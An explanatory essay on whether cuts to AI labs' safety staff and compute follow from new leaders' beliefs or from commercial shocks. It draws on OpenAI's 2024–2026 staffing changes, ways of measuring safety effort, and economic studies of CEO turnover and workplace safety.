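# Commercial shocks that coincide with leadership changes at AI labs

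## The question and the conditions for answering it

AI labs are the companies, or divisions of companies, that develop the most capable AI models. Each lab puts some of its staff, computing power and money into making its models less likely to cause serious harm, and the amount varies from year to year. Sometimes it falls soon after a lab gets a new leader. Because labs often change leaders in turbulent months, the turbulence could have caused the fall whoever was in charge, rather than the new leader's beliefs about how dangerous AI is.

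OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, went through such a stretch in 2024. On May 14, OpenAI (2024) announced that Jakub Pachocki would replace Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist. Sutskever had also led, with Jan Leike, the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems far more capable than people. Leike resigned the same month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. In August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a count by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April. By his count, about 16 remained of the roughly 30 employees who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning systems able to do most economically valuable work).

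Meanwhile the business was booming. OpenAI's annualized revenue, which is the latest month's revenue times 12, went from $1.6 billion in late 2023 to $3.4 billion about six months later, according to The Information. (An OpenAI spokesperson called the figures "inaccurate" without giving details, as The Decoder's *OpenAI revenue doubles to $3.4 billion in six months, report says* points out.)

Did the safety staff shrink because Sutskever no longer held the post, or because sales were growing so fast that the company wanted people on products? Kokotajlo's account includes some of each, describing a drift toward commercial work and a concentration of power in chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. If leaders' beliefs drive safety effort, it matters a great deal who runs a lab, but if business conditions drive it, a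 successor more worried about safety might have made much the same cuts.

### Terms

A lab's *safety allocation* is the staff, computing power and money it gives to making its models less likely to cause serious harm. Its *safety share* is that allocation divided by the lab's total of the same resource, for example safety staff over all staff. The share can fall even when the allocation doesn't, because the total can grow. OpenAI had more than 1,700 employees by September 2024, according to The Star's *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up* (2024), so Kokotajlo's 16 people made up a little under 1 percent of them. Had all 30 stayed, they would still have made up less than 2 percent. Four in five of those 1,700 had joined since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a safety team could have kept every member and still lost most of its share.

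A *leadership change* is the arrival, departure or replacement of someone who can set a lab's budget or priorities. This includes chief executives, board members and research heads.

A *commercial shock* is a sudden change in a lab's revenue, competition, costs or need for capital. Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) puts annualized revenue at $2 billion at the end of 2023 and $13 billion by August 2025, a growth rate of 3.2 times a year. At that rate, revenue would have reached roughly $3.4 billion by the middle of June 2024, almost exactly the figure that Altman reportedly gave staff, so the doubling fits the trend. Steady growth can reduce the share of a lab devoted to safety over several years, but it is a weaker explanation for a wave of resignations in one summer. Attributing those resignations to a shock would require evidence of something more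 abrupt, such as a rival's launch or an urgent need for cash.

*Confounding* occurs when a second cause changes along with the one under study, so researchers cannot separate their effects. The usual remedy is a *natural experiment*, an event outside the researchers' control that changes one cause but not the others, much as an experiment would.

Researchers use the term "natural experiment" loosely, as Titiunik (2020) complains in *Natural Experiments*. Some reserve it for real lotteries run by someone else, such as the one in which Texas state senators drew slips of paper from a bowl to find out whether they would serve two years or four. Others apply it to cases like Copenhagen's, where officials chose four of fifteen city districts to try out local government. Under Titiunik's own definition, the researcher neither designs nor carries out the assignment, does not know the probabilities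 behind it, and can point to an outside factor that made it a matter of chance. Chance alone does not make the two groups comparable, though. Illness, for instance, removes older leaders more often than younger ones, so a researcher still has to argue that labs with older leaders do not differ in other ways that affect safety spending.

### How a shock and a leadership change come to coincide

A commercial shock can cause a leadership change, because boards fire chief executives for things that no chief executive controls. In *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan (2015) studied 3,365 departures between 1993 and 2009 and found that a drop in the whole industry's performance from the 90th percentile to the 10th doubled the probability of a forced exit. *Product Market Competition Shocks, Firm Performance, and CEO Turnover* found that forced exits became more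 likely after large tariff cuts exposed an industry to foreign rivals. If a lab's board dismisses its leader during a slump while the finance office trims research, the safety team shrinks under a new leader who may have had nothing to do with it.

A commercial shock may also affect which leader the board chooses. In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) compared company policies after two kinds of chief executive departure. When the executive left for reasons unconnected with the firm, policies afterwards changed no more than usual. When the departure was related to the firm's situation, they changed a lot, and they changed more where the board probably had more candidates to choose from. That pattern suggests that boards choose successors for the policies they expect from them. Directors alarmed by a rival's product might likewise pick someone who thinks warnings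 of catastrophe are exaggerated. The new leader's beliefs would then be a real cause of cuts to the safety team, but the board would have chosen a leader with those beliefs because of the shock, so it would be wrong to credit either cause alone.

A single event can cause both a leadership change and staff departures. A lab that plans to sell shares to the public has reason to hire executives whom investors trust and a separate reason to trim teams that bring in no revenue. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described executive changes and a run of safety departures at OpenAI as the company prepared for a listing. The overlap makes the listing a possible cause of both but doesn't prove that it was. If the listing did cause both, keeping the old executives would not have kept the safety staff.

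**The change causes the shock.** Handovers are disruptive in themselves. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) cites research on national leaders in which annual economic growth was 0.2 percentage points lower for five years after an unexpected transition. At a lab, a departing research head might take colleagues along or found a competitor, and investors might delay funding until the lab is stable. The lab could then run short of money and lay off safety staff. The leadership change would have caused those layoffs, but the successor's beliefs would have played no part.

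### One equation with two unknowns

The problem fits in one line:

change in safety share = (effect of beliefs × change in beliefs) + (effect of business × change in business) + everything else

The change in beliefs is the difference between the old and new leaders' beliefs, measured for example by the probability each assigned to an AI catastrophe. The effect of beliefs is how many percentage points the safety share moves per unit of that difference. The business terms are defined the same way. "Everything else" includes new laws, scandals, measurement error and luck.

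*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) starts from a similar equation for countries. Growth in a given year equals a fixed level for the country, plus the leader's quality multiplied by the size of its effect, plus random error. The paper also allows the probability of a leadership change to depend on recent growth, which is the confounding problem.

Now take a lab whose safety share drops from 5 percent to 3 percent after a leadership change. Be generous and set "everything else" to zero. The two products must add up to −2 points, and these are some of the ways they can do it:

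| Due to beliefs | Due to business | What would have happened |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | The new leader cut the team and business played no part |
| 0 | −2 | Business pressure cut the team and the new leader's views played no part |
| −3 | +1 | The new leader cut harder, but extra revenue paid for some safety hires |
| +1 | −3 | The new leader shielded the team from a much larger squeeze |

Every row fits the data perfectly. In the last row, critics would be blaming a leader who had protected safety work. Measuring the drop more precisely would not show which row is correct, because there is one equation with two unknowns.

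More transitions help only if beliefs and commercial pressure do not always change in the same proportion. Suppose that in the case above, where the safety share fell by 2 points, the new leader was one unit less worried than the old one and commercial pressure rose by one unit. At a second lab, both changes are twice as large and the share falls by 4 points. This is the first equation multiplied by two, so it adds no information. At a third lab, the new leader is again one unit less worried, but commercial pressure stays flat and the share falls by half a point. That half point must come from beliefs. If beliefs also account for half a point at the first lab, commercial pressure accounts for the other 1.5 points. This calculation makes the strong assumptions that beliefs have the same effect at both labs and that nothing else affected the share, but it shows why one transition without a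 commercial shock can be more informative than several with one. Labs that kept their leaders can also help to estimate the effect of commercial pressure, through a method called difference-in-differences.

This problem remains even when the change is very large. China's economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9 percent a year after his death. In *National Leadership and Economic Growth*, Jones (2008) uses this contrast as an illustration but warns that a single example could be a coincidence. Jones and Olken had pooled 57 deaths in office for that reason. They found that growth shifted more than would be expected by chance, and estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raised annual growth by 1.5 percentage points.

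### Five questions to ask of any transition

1. Did the old and new leaders differ in their stated beliefs about catastrophic risk before the change?
2. Did that leader control the budget?
3. Was the timing unrelated to business?
4. Did nothing else that affects safety work happen in the same window?
5. Was safety allocation measured the same way before and after?

A "no" to any of them spoils a particular part of the equation.

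If the two leaders held the same beliefs, the transition can't be used to measure the effect of beliefs. Jones and Olken make the same point about their own test, which detects no effect when successive leaders are alike, even if leaders matter enormously. The statements have to predate the change because a leader who has just cut a safety team has a motive to describe the risks as small.

Leaders who clearly differ in their beliefs also differ in other ways. *Can Close Election Regression Discontinuity Designs Identify Effects of Winning Politician Characteristics?* (Marshall, 2024) shows how hard it is to separate such differences. Many political scientists try to isolate the effect of a trait such as education by comparing districts where a university graduate narrowly beat a non-graduate with districts where the reverse happened. But if voters like graduates, a graduate who only just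 wins probably has some other drawback, such as an unpopular platform, and the comparison includes the effect of that too. Similarly, a board might accept a chief executive with unfashionable worries about AI only if that person is unusually good at raising money. A clean transition therefore shows the effect of replacing one whole person with another. That is enough to predict what a similar succession would do, but isolating the effect of beliefs takes further evidence, such as records of why the leader made each cut.

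Control of the budget matters because a leader's beliefs can change staffing only if the leader has authority over it. Jones and Olken found that economic growth shifted after the deaths of autocrats, especially those who faced few constraints, but found no such shift in democracies. Altman was chief executive of OpenAI both before and after May 2024, so the contrast between Sutskever and Pachocki is informative only if the chief scientist had a real say over the number of safety researchers. Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives affect how their firms perform, which is a reason to doubt that corporate leaders matter much. But performance also depends on customers and competitors, while a leader controls a team's size much more directly. Consistent with this distinction, the same study found that American governors influence fiscal policy but not their states' overall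 prosperity.

The best case for timing is an *exogenous departure*, an exit for reasons unrelated to the business, such as illness or death. Of 105 national leaders who died in office, Jones and Olken excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because unrest can prompt an assassination. They kept the 57 deaths from natural causes and accidents for which growth data existed. With only a handful of AI labs, nobody can expect to collect that many cases.

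Even if the timing of a leadership change is effectively random, unrelated events can coincide with it. Across dozens of leaders' deaths, the effects of those events tend to cancel out, but in a single transition one coincidence can account for the whole result. A study of one transition therefore needs to check what else happened in the same window, including commercial shocks. In OpenAI's window, between November 2023 and August 2024, three directors focused on AGI safety left the board, the company set up a new safety and security committee, and it hired a chief financial officer and a chief product officer, by Goldman's account.

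The change in safety share has to be measured consistently, because a researcher who changes teams but keeps doing the same work counts as a loss if staff are counted by team but not if they are counted by the work they do. Kokotajlo's count was a former employee's estimate. It covered people working on AGI and left out those who worked on the safety of current models, and some of the superalignment staff had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. When OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, its staff also went to other teams (Fortune, 2024). In July 2026 the company put safety and research under one leader, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relates that the Financial Times reported the end of the group that assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models, while OpenAI maintained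 that the group still existed.

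## Measuring a lab's safety effort before and after a change of leader

Anyone studying whether safety work shrank under a new leader mostly has to estimate it from outside the lab, using staff lists, papers, job advertisements and occasional disclosures about computing power. All of these measures can rise while safety work falls. Several also respond directly to commercial shocks, which makes it harder to separate a shock's effect from a leader's.

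### Counting people

Parmy Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gave "a rough estimate" of how leading labs divide their staff. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Roughly 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

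The labs' shares vary widely around the average. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees at the time, so its share was around 4.4 percent, against less than 3 percent for the other three combined. Olson has not disclosed the method, and as Mentat points out, "safety" can mean several jobs. Some people study how to control future models, while others attack current models to find weaknesses, police misuse by customers, or write policy. A lab could double one of these groups and halve another without changing the total.

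A survey from the year before, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), gave far smaller numbers. It estimated that 15 people worked on technical safety at OpenAI, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 5 in Meta's superintelligence group, plus 10 each on governance at OpenAI and DeepMind. Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made "an intuitive guess" for each organization. The technical figures include only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

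Readers objected that the lab figures were too low. One thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the survey's figures for past years had been revised upward since the 2022 edition, and suggested that it might be undercounting the current total by 50 to 100 percent. The author attributed the revisions to a longer list of organizations and a simpler model, but agreed that the count could be missing people at Anthropic and DeepMind, where many staff might work on safety only some of the time.

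The simpler model is a bigger problem for studying leadership changes because it gives each organization its 2025 staff count in every year since its founding. It shows DeepMind, for example, with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. The survey can still show roughly how the whole field grew as new organizations appeared, but the model's estimate for any single lab is the same every year, so it can't show whether staffing changed under a new leader.

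A researcher also can't build a history by joining different people's counts. Goldman reported Kokotajlo's estimate of about 16 AGI safety staff at OpenAI in August 2024. The field survey lists 15 technical staff in 2025, and Olson's column gives about 200 in March 2026. The last two figures would imply a thirteenfold increase in about a year. OpenAI may well have hired safety staff in that time, but the likelier explanation for most of the jump is that Olson counted a much wider set of jobs.

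A crude definition of safety effort that stays the same is more useful here than a good one that changes. If a count always misses half the safety staff, a real fall from 100 people to 60 appears as a fall from 50 to 30, which still gives the correct drop of 40 percent.

### The denominator problem

The share of employees who work on safety can be misleading even when safety staff are counted perfectly. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. According to *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026), the new hires would mostly work in product development, engineering, research and sales. The table starts from Olson's 200 safety staff and shows how different decisions would change the share.

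| What happens | Safety staff | All staff | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 4,500 | 4.4% |
| The company grows and the safety team stays the same size | 200 | 8,000 | 2.5% |
| The safety team grows by half | 300 | 8,000 | 3.8% |
| The safety team keeps pace | 356 | 8,000 | 4.4% |
| A slump: the company cuts a third of all staff and a quarter of safety staff | 150 | 3,000 | 5.0% |

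The share falls by almost half in the second row, where nobody has lost a job, and rises in the last row, where 50 safety staff have lost their jobs.

Hiring follows sales, so the share of a lab's staff who work on safety can change whatever its leader believes. A boom lowers that share, so a leader who arrives during one will tend to look careless by this measure. Layoffs in a slump can raise it, which will tend to make a leader who arrives then look conscientious.

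The simplest remedy is to report the number of safety staff and the total number of staff as well as the ratio between them. It also helps to calculate the ratio of safety staff to research staff, which sales hiring does not affect. Which ratio is better depends on the question. If OpenAI hires 2,000 salespeople, its safety researchers have roughly the same models to examine as before. But if it hires 2,000 people to build stronger models, the same 200 safety researchers have more to keep up with, so the falling share reflects a real change.

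### When a lab dissolves a team

The closure of a safety team is, by itself, weak evidence of how much safety work continues. OpenAI closed an alignment team in February 2026 and reassigned its seven members, according to the blog post *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (Intelligibberish, 2026). How much work was lost depends on what they did next. If each still spent three days of a five-day week on the same research, the loss would equal 2.8 full-time jobs, not seven.

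Moving people sometimes makes sense for safety. A researcher who joins the group training the next model can change that model directly, while a separate team may only get to comment on it. But a headcount doesn't measure the loss of a team's manager, who can ask for staff and chips, or of colleagues who notice when product deadlines start to take time from the research. Intelligibberish describes the team's former leader, Joshua Achiam, as having become "chief futurist", with no team and no operational authority over safety. If that is right, the lab could have kept all seven people's work going and still left safety with less influence over decisions.

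To find out whether closing a safety team reduced safety work, a researcher can record what each member worked on before, where they went, and what they were working on six and twelve months later. The later checks matter because a transferred researcher may finish an old safety project and then start on a product. Tracking individuals also helps avoid counting a new safety team as added effort when the lab has filled it with people who were already doing the work. It also avoids arguments over whether a team still exists, such as the one about OpenAI's Preparedness group.

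### Publications

Papers and blog posts look like a promising record of a lab's safety effort because they have dates and authors, and outsiders can collect them years later. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke (2026) gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke gave each title to a language model, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities (making models more able) or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to estimate how likely a publication on a given date was to be about safety.

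The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic, where Finke called the decline "very robust". The decline was surprising because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. Finke suggested that this reputation mostly dates from 2023, but also that Anthropic's product teams may simply have started to post more.

A reader of the version that Finke posted to a discussion forum found another problem. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had not collected. Suppose that in one year the main page carries 20 posts, 8 of them about safety, and the alignment blog carries 10 more safety posts. The safety share is 40 percent on the main page alone and 60 percent across both. If safety researchers gradually moved their posts to the alignment blog, the main page's safety share would fall even if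 they wrote as much as before. Finke agreed to add the missing posts in a second version.

A more basic objection in the same discussion was that labs rarely publish research that improves their best models, because competitors would use it, but are often happy to publish safety work. Finke had expected labs to publish successful capabilities results after a delay of about six months, but the commenter replied that they mostly don't. DeepMind also publishes a lot of work on scientific problems that has little to do with its Gemini models, which lowers its safety share relative to the other labs.

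Secrecy does more damage to a before-and-after study than to a snapshot, because it changes with competition. For example, a lab might complete 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects every year. When competition is weak, it publishes 15 of the safety projects and 30 of the capabilities projects, so a third of its publications are about safety. Then a rival launches a better product, and the lab still publishes 15 safety projects but only 10 capabilities projects. The safety share of its publications rises to 60 percent, although its research hasn't changed. If a new leader arrived that year, they would wrongly get credit for the increase.

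OpenAI's numbers are also small, at 59 posts over ten years, or about six a year. If each post independently has an even chance of being about safety, then about 11 percent of six-post years will have at most one safety post by chance alone. Such a year is weak evidence of a change in safety effort, even if it follows a change of leader. DeepMind's index has nearly 80 papers a year, so it can support finer comparisons.

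Finke acknowledged most of these limits and said the biggest fault was counting every publication equally, since a short post counts as much as a year's work by twenty people. Weighting publications by their number of authors would help, as would dropping the rounding step. With rounding, ten titles that each have a 45 percent chance of being about safety count as zero safety publications, even though the best guess is four or five.

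Which work counts as "safety" is a matter of judgment, and the choice changes the result considerably. Anthropic's *Research* page counts posts by team, for a total of 232. Alignment and interpretability account for 85 of them, or 37 percent. Adding the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models for dangerous abilities, brings the share to 53 percent, and adding the team that studies effects on society brings it to 66 percent. These are running totals, so a researcher measuring one quarter's output has to save the page at the start and end of the quarter and subtract.

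Publications also lag behind the research. A paper that appears three months after a new research head takes over probably comes from work that the previous head approved.

### Job postings

Job advertisements indicate a lab's future hiring. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, by Denain and Hutcheson (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, categorizes the roles that labs were advertising in early March 2026. Over a year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17 to 31 percent of open roles at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Research made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

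The analysis has no separate category for safety, so it doesn't report what share of openings were in safety. Someone could estimate that share by reading the advertisements, but the sample would be small. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development made up 3 percent of its list, which implies about 700 total openings and about 50 in research. Safety roles would presumably be a fraction of those 50 plus a few elsewhere, so a handful of new listings would change the share noticeably.

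Job listings are also hard to interpret. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advertisement might lead to ten hires, one or none, and that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet. A worse problem for safety teams is that postings bear only on hires, while a team's size also depends on departures. After a dozen resignations a lab may advertise a dozen replacements, so safety postings would surge when the team was at its smallest.

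Job postings are probably more useful for measuring commercial changes at a lab. When the sales share of openings almost doubles in a year, as it did at Anthropic, the lab's business is changing, and researchers can compare the date of that change with the date a leader left.

### Computing power

A safety researcher without chips can't run large experiments, so computing power may be a better measure of a lab's priorities than headcount. Outsiders could also, in principle, check it more easily. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. In September 2026 the company proposed that labs report how they divide their computing power, and gave a snapshot of its own allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

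Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development computing between July 13 and July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This is a rough measurement because it covers a single week, and a lab's computing use can vary sharply from week to week. If a big training run had ended the week before, and the safety teams had kept the same number of chips while everyone else used far fewer, the share would have been higher without any change of policy.

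Another figure in circulation, 5 percent, is an assumption rather than a measurement. It comes from Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of a lab that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and paying customers. Gan examines which use should give up chips if the lab needs more for safety. The calculation needs a starting division, so Gan chose 50 percent for capabilities, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, and labeled these shares "Assumed" in the paper's list of inputs.

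Gan compares the 5 percent with Anthropic's 6 percent, but the two figures have different denominators. Anthropic's is a share of research computing, while Gan's is a share of all computing, including what customers use. In Gan's imaginary lab, research of both kinds takes 55 percent of the chips, so safety gets 5/55, or about 9 percent, of research computing. That is about one and a half times the share Anthropic reported.

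The choice of denominator also affects comparisons over time. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024 and about half in 2025. If safety had received a steady 6 percent of the research portion, its share of the total budget would have dropped from 4.5 percent to 3 percent as more computing went to serving customers.

No lab publishes a series of such figures, partly because a lab that doesn't routinely label its computing jobs has no past figures to release. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing describes computing power as a single pool that the company assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and Gan notes that even the one-week estimate depended on best-effort labels.

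Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. The evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was not studying safety budgets, but rivals would also learn a good deal about a lab's plans from a detailed breakdown of its chips.

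Measured safety effort also depends on what counts as safety. In August 2026 OpenAI said its new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. (This is unrelated to the 20 percent of computing power that OpenAI promised to alignment research in 2023.) Suppose a lab uses 100 units of computing, 5 of them for safety research, and then adds 20 units of monitoring. The safety share rises from 5 percent to 21 percent if monitoring counts as safety work, but falls to 4 percent if it doesn't, because the total has grown.

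Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a standard way to separate capabilities work from other work. They accept that no definition can be exact, and they prefer to count doubtful cases as capabilities work. This makes sense for their purpose, which is to limit how fast labs improve their models. But using the same rule to measure safety effort would produce an undercount, since plenty of safety research also makes models more useful. The undercount would not much distort a before-and-after comparison as long as the mix of projects stayed similar.

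*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has the most detailed plan for a public series on how labs use their compute. Each lab would log who ran each job, on which chips and for how long, convert usage on different chips to a common unit, and sort the jobs into categories using both AI and human review. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of some randomly chosen projects that are not capabilities research. An independent auditor would check the result. In the paper's made-up example, capabilities research takes 64 percent of compute, other research 4 percent, and classifiers that screen for misuse 4 percent.

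Dean and Larsen worry about labs that hide work on outside computers or pass off capabilities research as something else. They think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even if a lab tries to cheat. That may be accurate enough to check whether a lab has cut capabilities research from two thirds of its chips to one fifth. But if the error means 6 percent of all computing, it is larger than the entire safety share in their example, and a new leader could halve that share without the audit detecting it.

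### What to collect, and how often

Since no single measure is safe to rely on, a researcher would want several, each kept under fixed definitions.

| Series | What to record | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Names, teams and tasks, under one narrow and one broad definition | Monthly |
| Total staff and research staff | Both totals, on the same date as the safety count | Monthly |
| Transfers and departures | Each person's work before and after | When it happens, then after 6 and 12 months |
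| Job postings | The text of every safety opening, when it appeared and vanished, and the total number of openings | Weekly |
| Publications | Everything on all of a lab's sites, with authors, dates and unrounded safety probabilities | Monthly, analyzed by year |
| Computing power | Use by category, with monitoring and idle chips listed separately | Every two weeks, averaged over a quarter |

Monthly staff counts are useful because a lab's leadership and its market can both change within one year. If a research head leaves in May and a rival launches a product in September, two annual figures will show only that the safety team shrank. Monthly figures can show whether the decline began before the departure, between the two events, or after the launch. Job postings need to be collected more often because they disappear. Some labs publish too few papers to compare over periods shorter than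 a year.

Data collection also has to begin before anyone knows a leader will leave. At least a year of earlier data would show whether the safety team was already shrinking, and the same data from labs that kept their leaders would show what was happening in the rest of the industry. Whenever a definition has to change, data should be collected under both the old and new versions for a few months, so that a jump like the one from 15 people to 200 isn't mistaken for hiring.

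A researcher can recover part of this record for past transitions. Publications are dated, many people list their old jobs on LinkedIn, and web archives hold some careers pages. The computing figures are much harder to reconstruct. Anthropic's published estimate covers one week in July 2026, so for earlier leadership changes, the evidence about who got the chips is mostly what people inside the labs have chosen to say.

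## Checking whether business conditions caused the change of leader

Even perfect records of a lab's safety staff would not show why its leader changed. If business trouble pushed the old leader out or decided who came next, then that trouble, as well as the new leader, could have caused a later cut to the safety team. Economists have studied this problem with data on thousands of ordinary companies, enough to separate departures caused by business conditions from other departures.

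### Who loses the job in a bad year

Jenter and Kanaan found that boards dismiss more chief executives during industry-wide slumps. In theory, such slumps shouldn't lead to dismissals. A company's results depend on the executive's ability, the company's own luck, and conditions that all its competitors share, and directors can remove the effect of the shared conditions by comparing the company with its competitors. If sales fall 10 percent at one software company and at all its rivals, its directors have learned nothing about their chief executive.

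In an earlier version of their paper, which used 1,590 departures, 384 of them forced, Jenter and Kanaan tested five explanations for why executives are more likely to lose their jobs in a bad year. Two held up better than the others: results in a slump may reveal more about ability than results in a boom, or boards may blame executives for bad luck. The extra risk fell almost entirely on executives whose companies were doing worse than their peers, perhaps because the others could point to their competitors' weaker results.

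Someone studying an AI lab should note the state of the market and the lab's place in it on the day the leader left. Leaving while the lab trails its rivals in a bad market fits the pattern of a business-driven exit. If the lab was ahead, something else probably explains the exit.

Resignations need separate treatment because a head of safety research may quit over earlier cuts to the staff or chips available for safety work.

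### Hiring someone to make a change

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce sorted chief executives' departures by cause. Their summary of an early version, which Small (2011) posted as *Managers Who Lack Style*, covers 8,615 companies between 1990 and 2007. They treated a departure as exogenous if the executive died or left because of poor health, and in some tests if the executive retired normally. They found no significant abnormal change in asset growth, investment, borrowing or profitability after these departures.

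"Abnormal" matters in that sentence because company policies change every year. The average change in investment after a death would not be useful, since some new leaders will want more investment and others less. If half of them raised it by 5 points and half cut it by 5, the average change would be zero even though every one of them had made a difference. Fee and his co-authors measured the size of the changes instead.

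The swings were unusually large only after other kinds of exit, so Fee and colleagues concluded that the effects of a leader's style are "anticipated by the board". On this view, directors often decide on a change first and then find someone to carry it out.

A lab's directors might conclude in March that research costs too much, then in June hire an executive known for shipping products, who breaks up the safety team in September. An outsider would see a new leader with relaxed views about risk, followed by a cut. But if that executive had turned down the job, the directors would have hired someone similar, and the team would probably have gone anyway. To test this, a researcher would want board minutes, the brief given to recruiters, the names of the other finalists, and any sign that cuts had begun before June.

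The lack of policy swings after leaders die or fall ill is harder to interpret. It could mean that chief executives make little difference to these policies, or that a board that was happy with the old leader looks for a similar one. A death or illness makes the timing of the change accidental, but the board still chooses the successor, and business conditions at the time can influence that choice. The ideal case would be a lab that had named a deputy years earlier, who then took over automatically.

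A lab could dismiss its whole safety team without much effect on its asset growth or borrowing, so a study of those outcomes can't rule out large effects on a team that makes up 4 or 5 percent of the staff.

### Chief executives in hospital

The best evidence that individual leaders matter comes from Denmark, where researchers can match company records to hospital records. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) compared companies' results in years when the chief executive was in hospital for a time with their results in other years under the same person. The board had not replaced anyone, so its choice of leader could not explain the difference.

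The study covered nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized companies from 1996 to 2012, according to INSEAD, the business school where Bennedsen teaches. A chief executive's hospital stay of five to seven days reduced profitability by 7 percent in the year of the illness. Stays of ten days or more reduced return on assets by one percentage point; return on assets averaged a little over 9 percent in an earlier version of the study. The effect was less than half as large when other senior managers were hospitalized.

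Hospital stays are also easier to study than deaths because they are more common. In that earlier version, *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2012) studied 8,798 companies and found that chief executives were in hospital in 6.5 percent of company-years and died in 0.2 percent. They worried that something about a struggling company might affect how long its boss stayed in hospital, so they used the share of patients across Denmark who had long stays for each medical condition, which no single company can influence. This deals well with the worry about length of stay, but less fully with the possibility that business trouble makes people ill in the first place.

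The effects were larger for younger chief executives, in growing companies and in industries that rely on skilled staff. AI labs are growing very fast and employ mostly skilled staff, so on this evidence their leaders should matter more than most. But the Danish companies were much smaller, with average sales of about $25 million a year in the 2012 version, and a boss at a company of that size can know every project personally.

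None of this tests the effect of leaders' beliefs, because a leader who goes into hospital is absent for a while but returns with the same opinions. One lab's leader might expect AI to cause a catastrophe, while another's thinks the idea is silly. If both leaders spent a week in hospital and both labs' profits fell by 7 percent, that would show that each lab needed its leader, but not how many safety researchers either lab would hire.

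Researchers could learn something about beliefs from a leader's absence if they measured safety work instead of profits. If safety projects stalled whenever the worried leader was away but continued as normal when the unworried one was, that would suggest the worried leader had been protecting them. But labs seldom change staff numbers within a week or two, so the study would need longer absences or a measure that changes faster, such as how many computing requests from safety teams the lab approved each day.

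### When only the money changes

A commercial shock is a serious rival explanation for a change in a lab's safety effort only if financial conditions can change that effort without a new leader. Research on safety in older fields suggests that they can.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from American workplaces to the finances of the companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. A one-standard-deviation rise in a company's debt, relative to its assets, was associated with 5.6 percent more injuries the following year, and 6.5 percent more injuries that kept the worker off the job for at least a day. Injuries were correlated with past debt but not with present or future debt, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the borrowing.

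Debt could still be a sign of something else, such as bad management. So Cohn and Wardlaw studied three events that changed some companies' cash flow but not others': a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought back from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and the big swings in oil prices during the 2000s. They compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones before and after each event. On average, a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow reduced injuries by an estimated 8.4 to 11.9 percent. A company's exposure to one event was almost unrelated to its exposure to the others, so a hidden factor would have had to produce the same pattern three times by coincidence.

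Cohn and Wardlaw think safety spending is easy to cut because it pays off slowly and because serious accidents are rare, which makes the benefit hard to demonstrate to investors. Both reasons apply more strongly to research on preventing an AI catastrophe, where there is no past accident rate to improve on.

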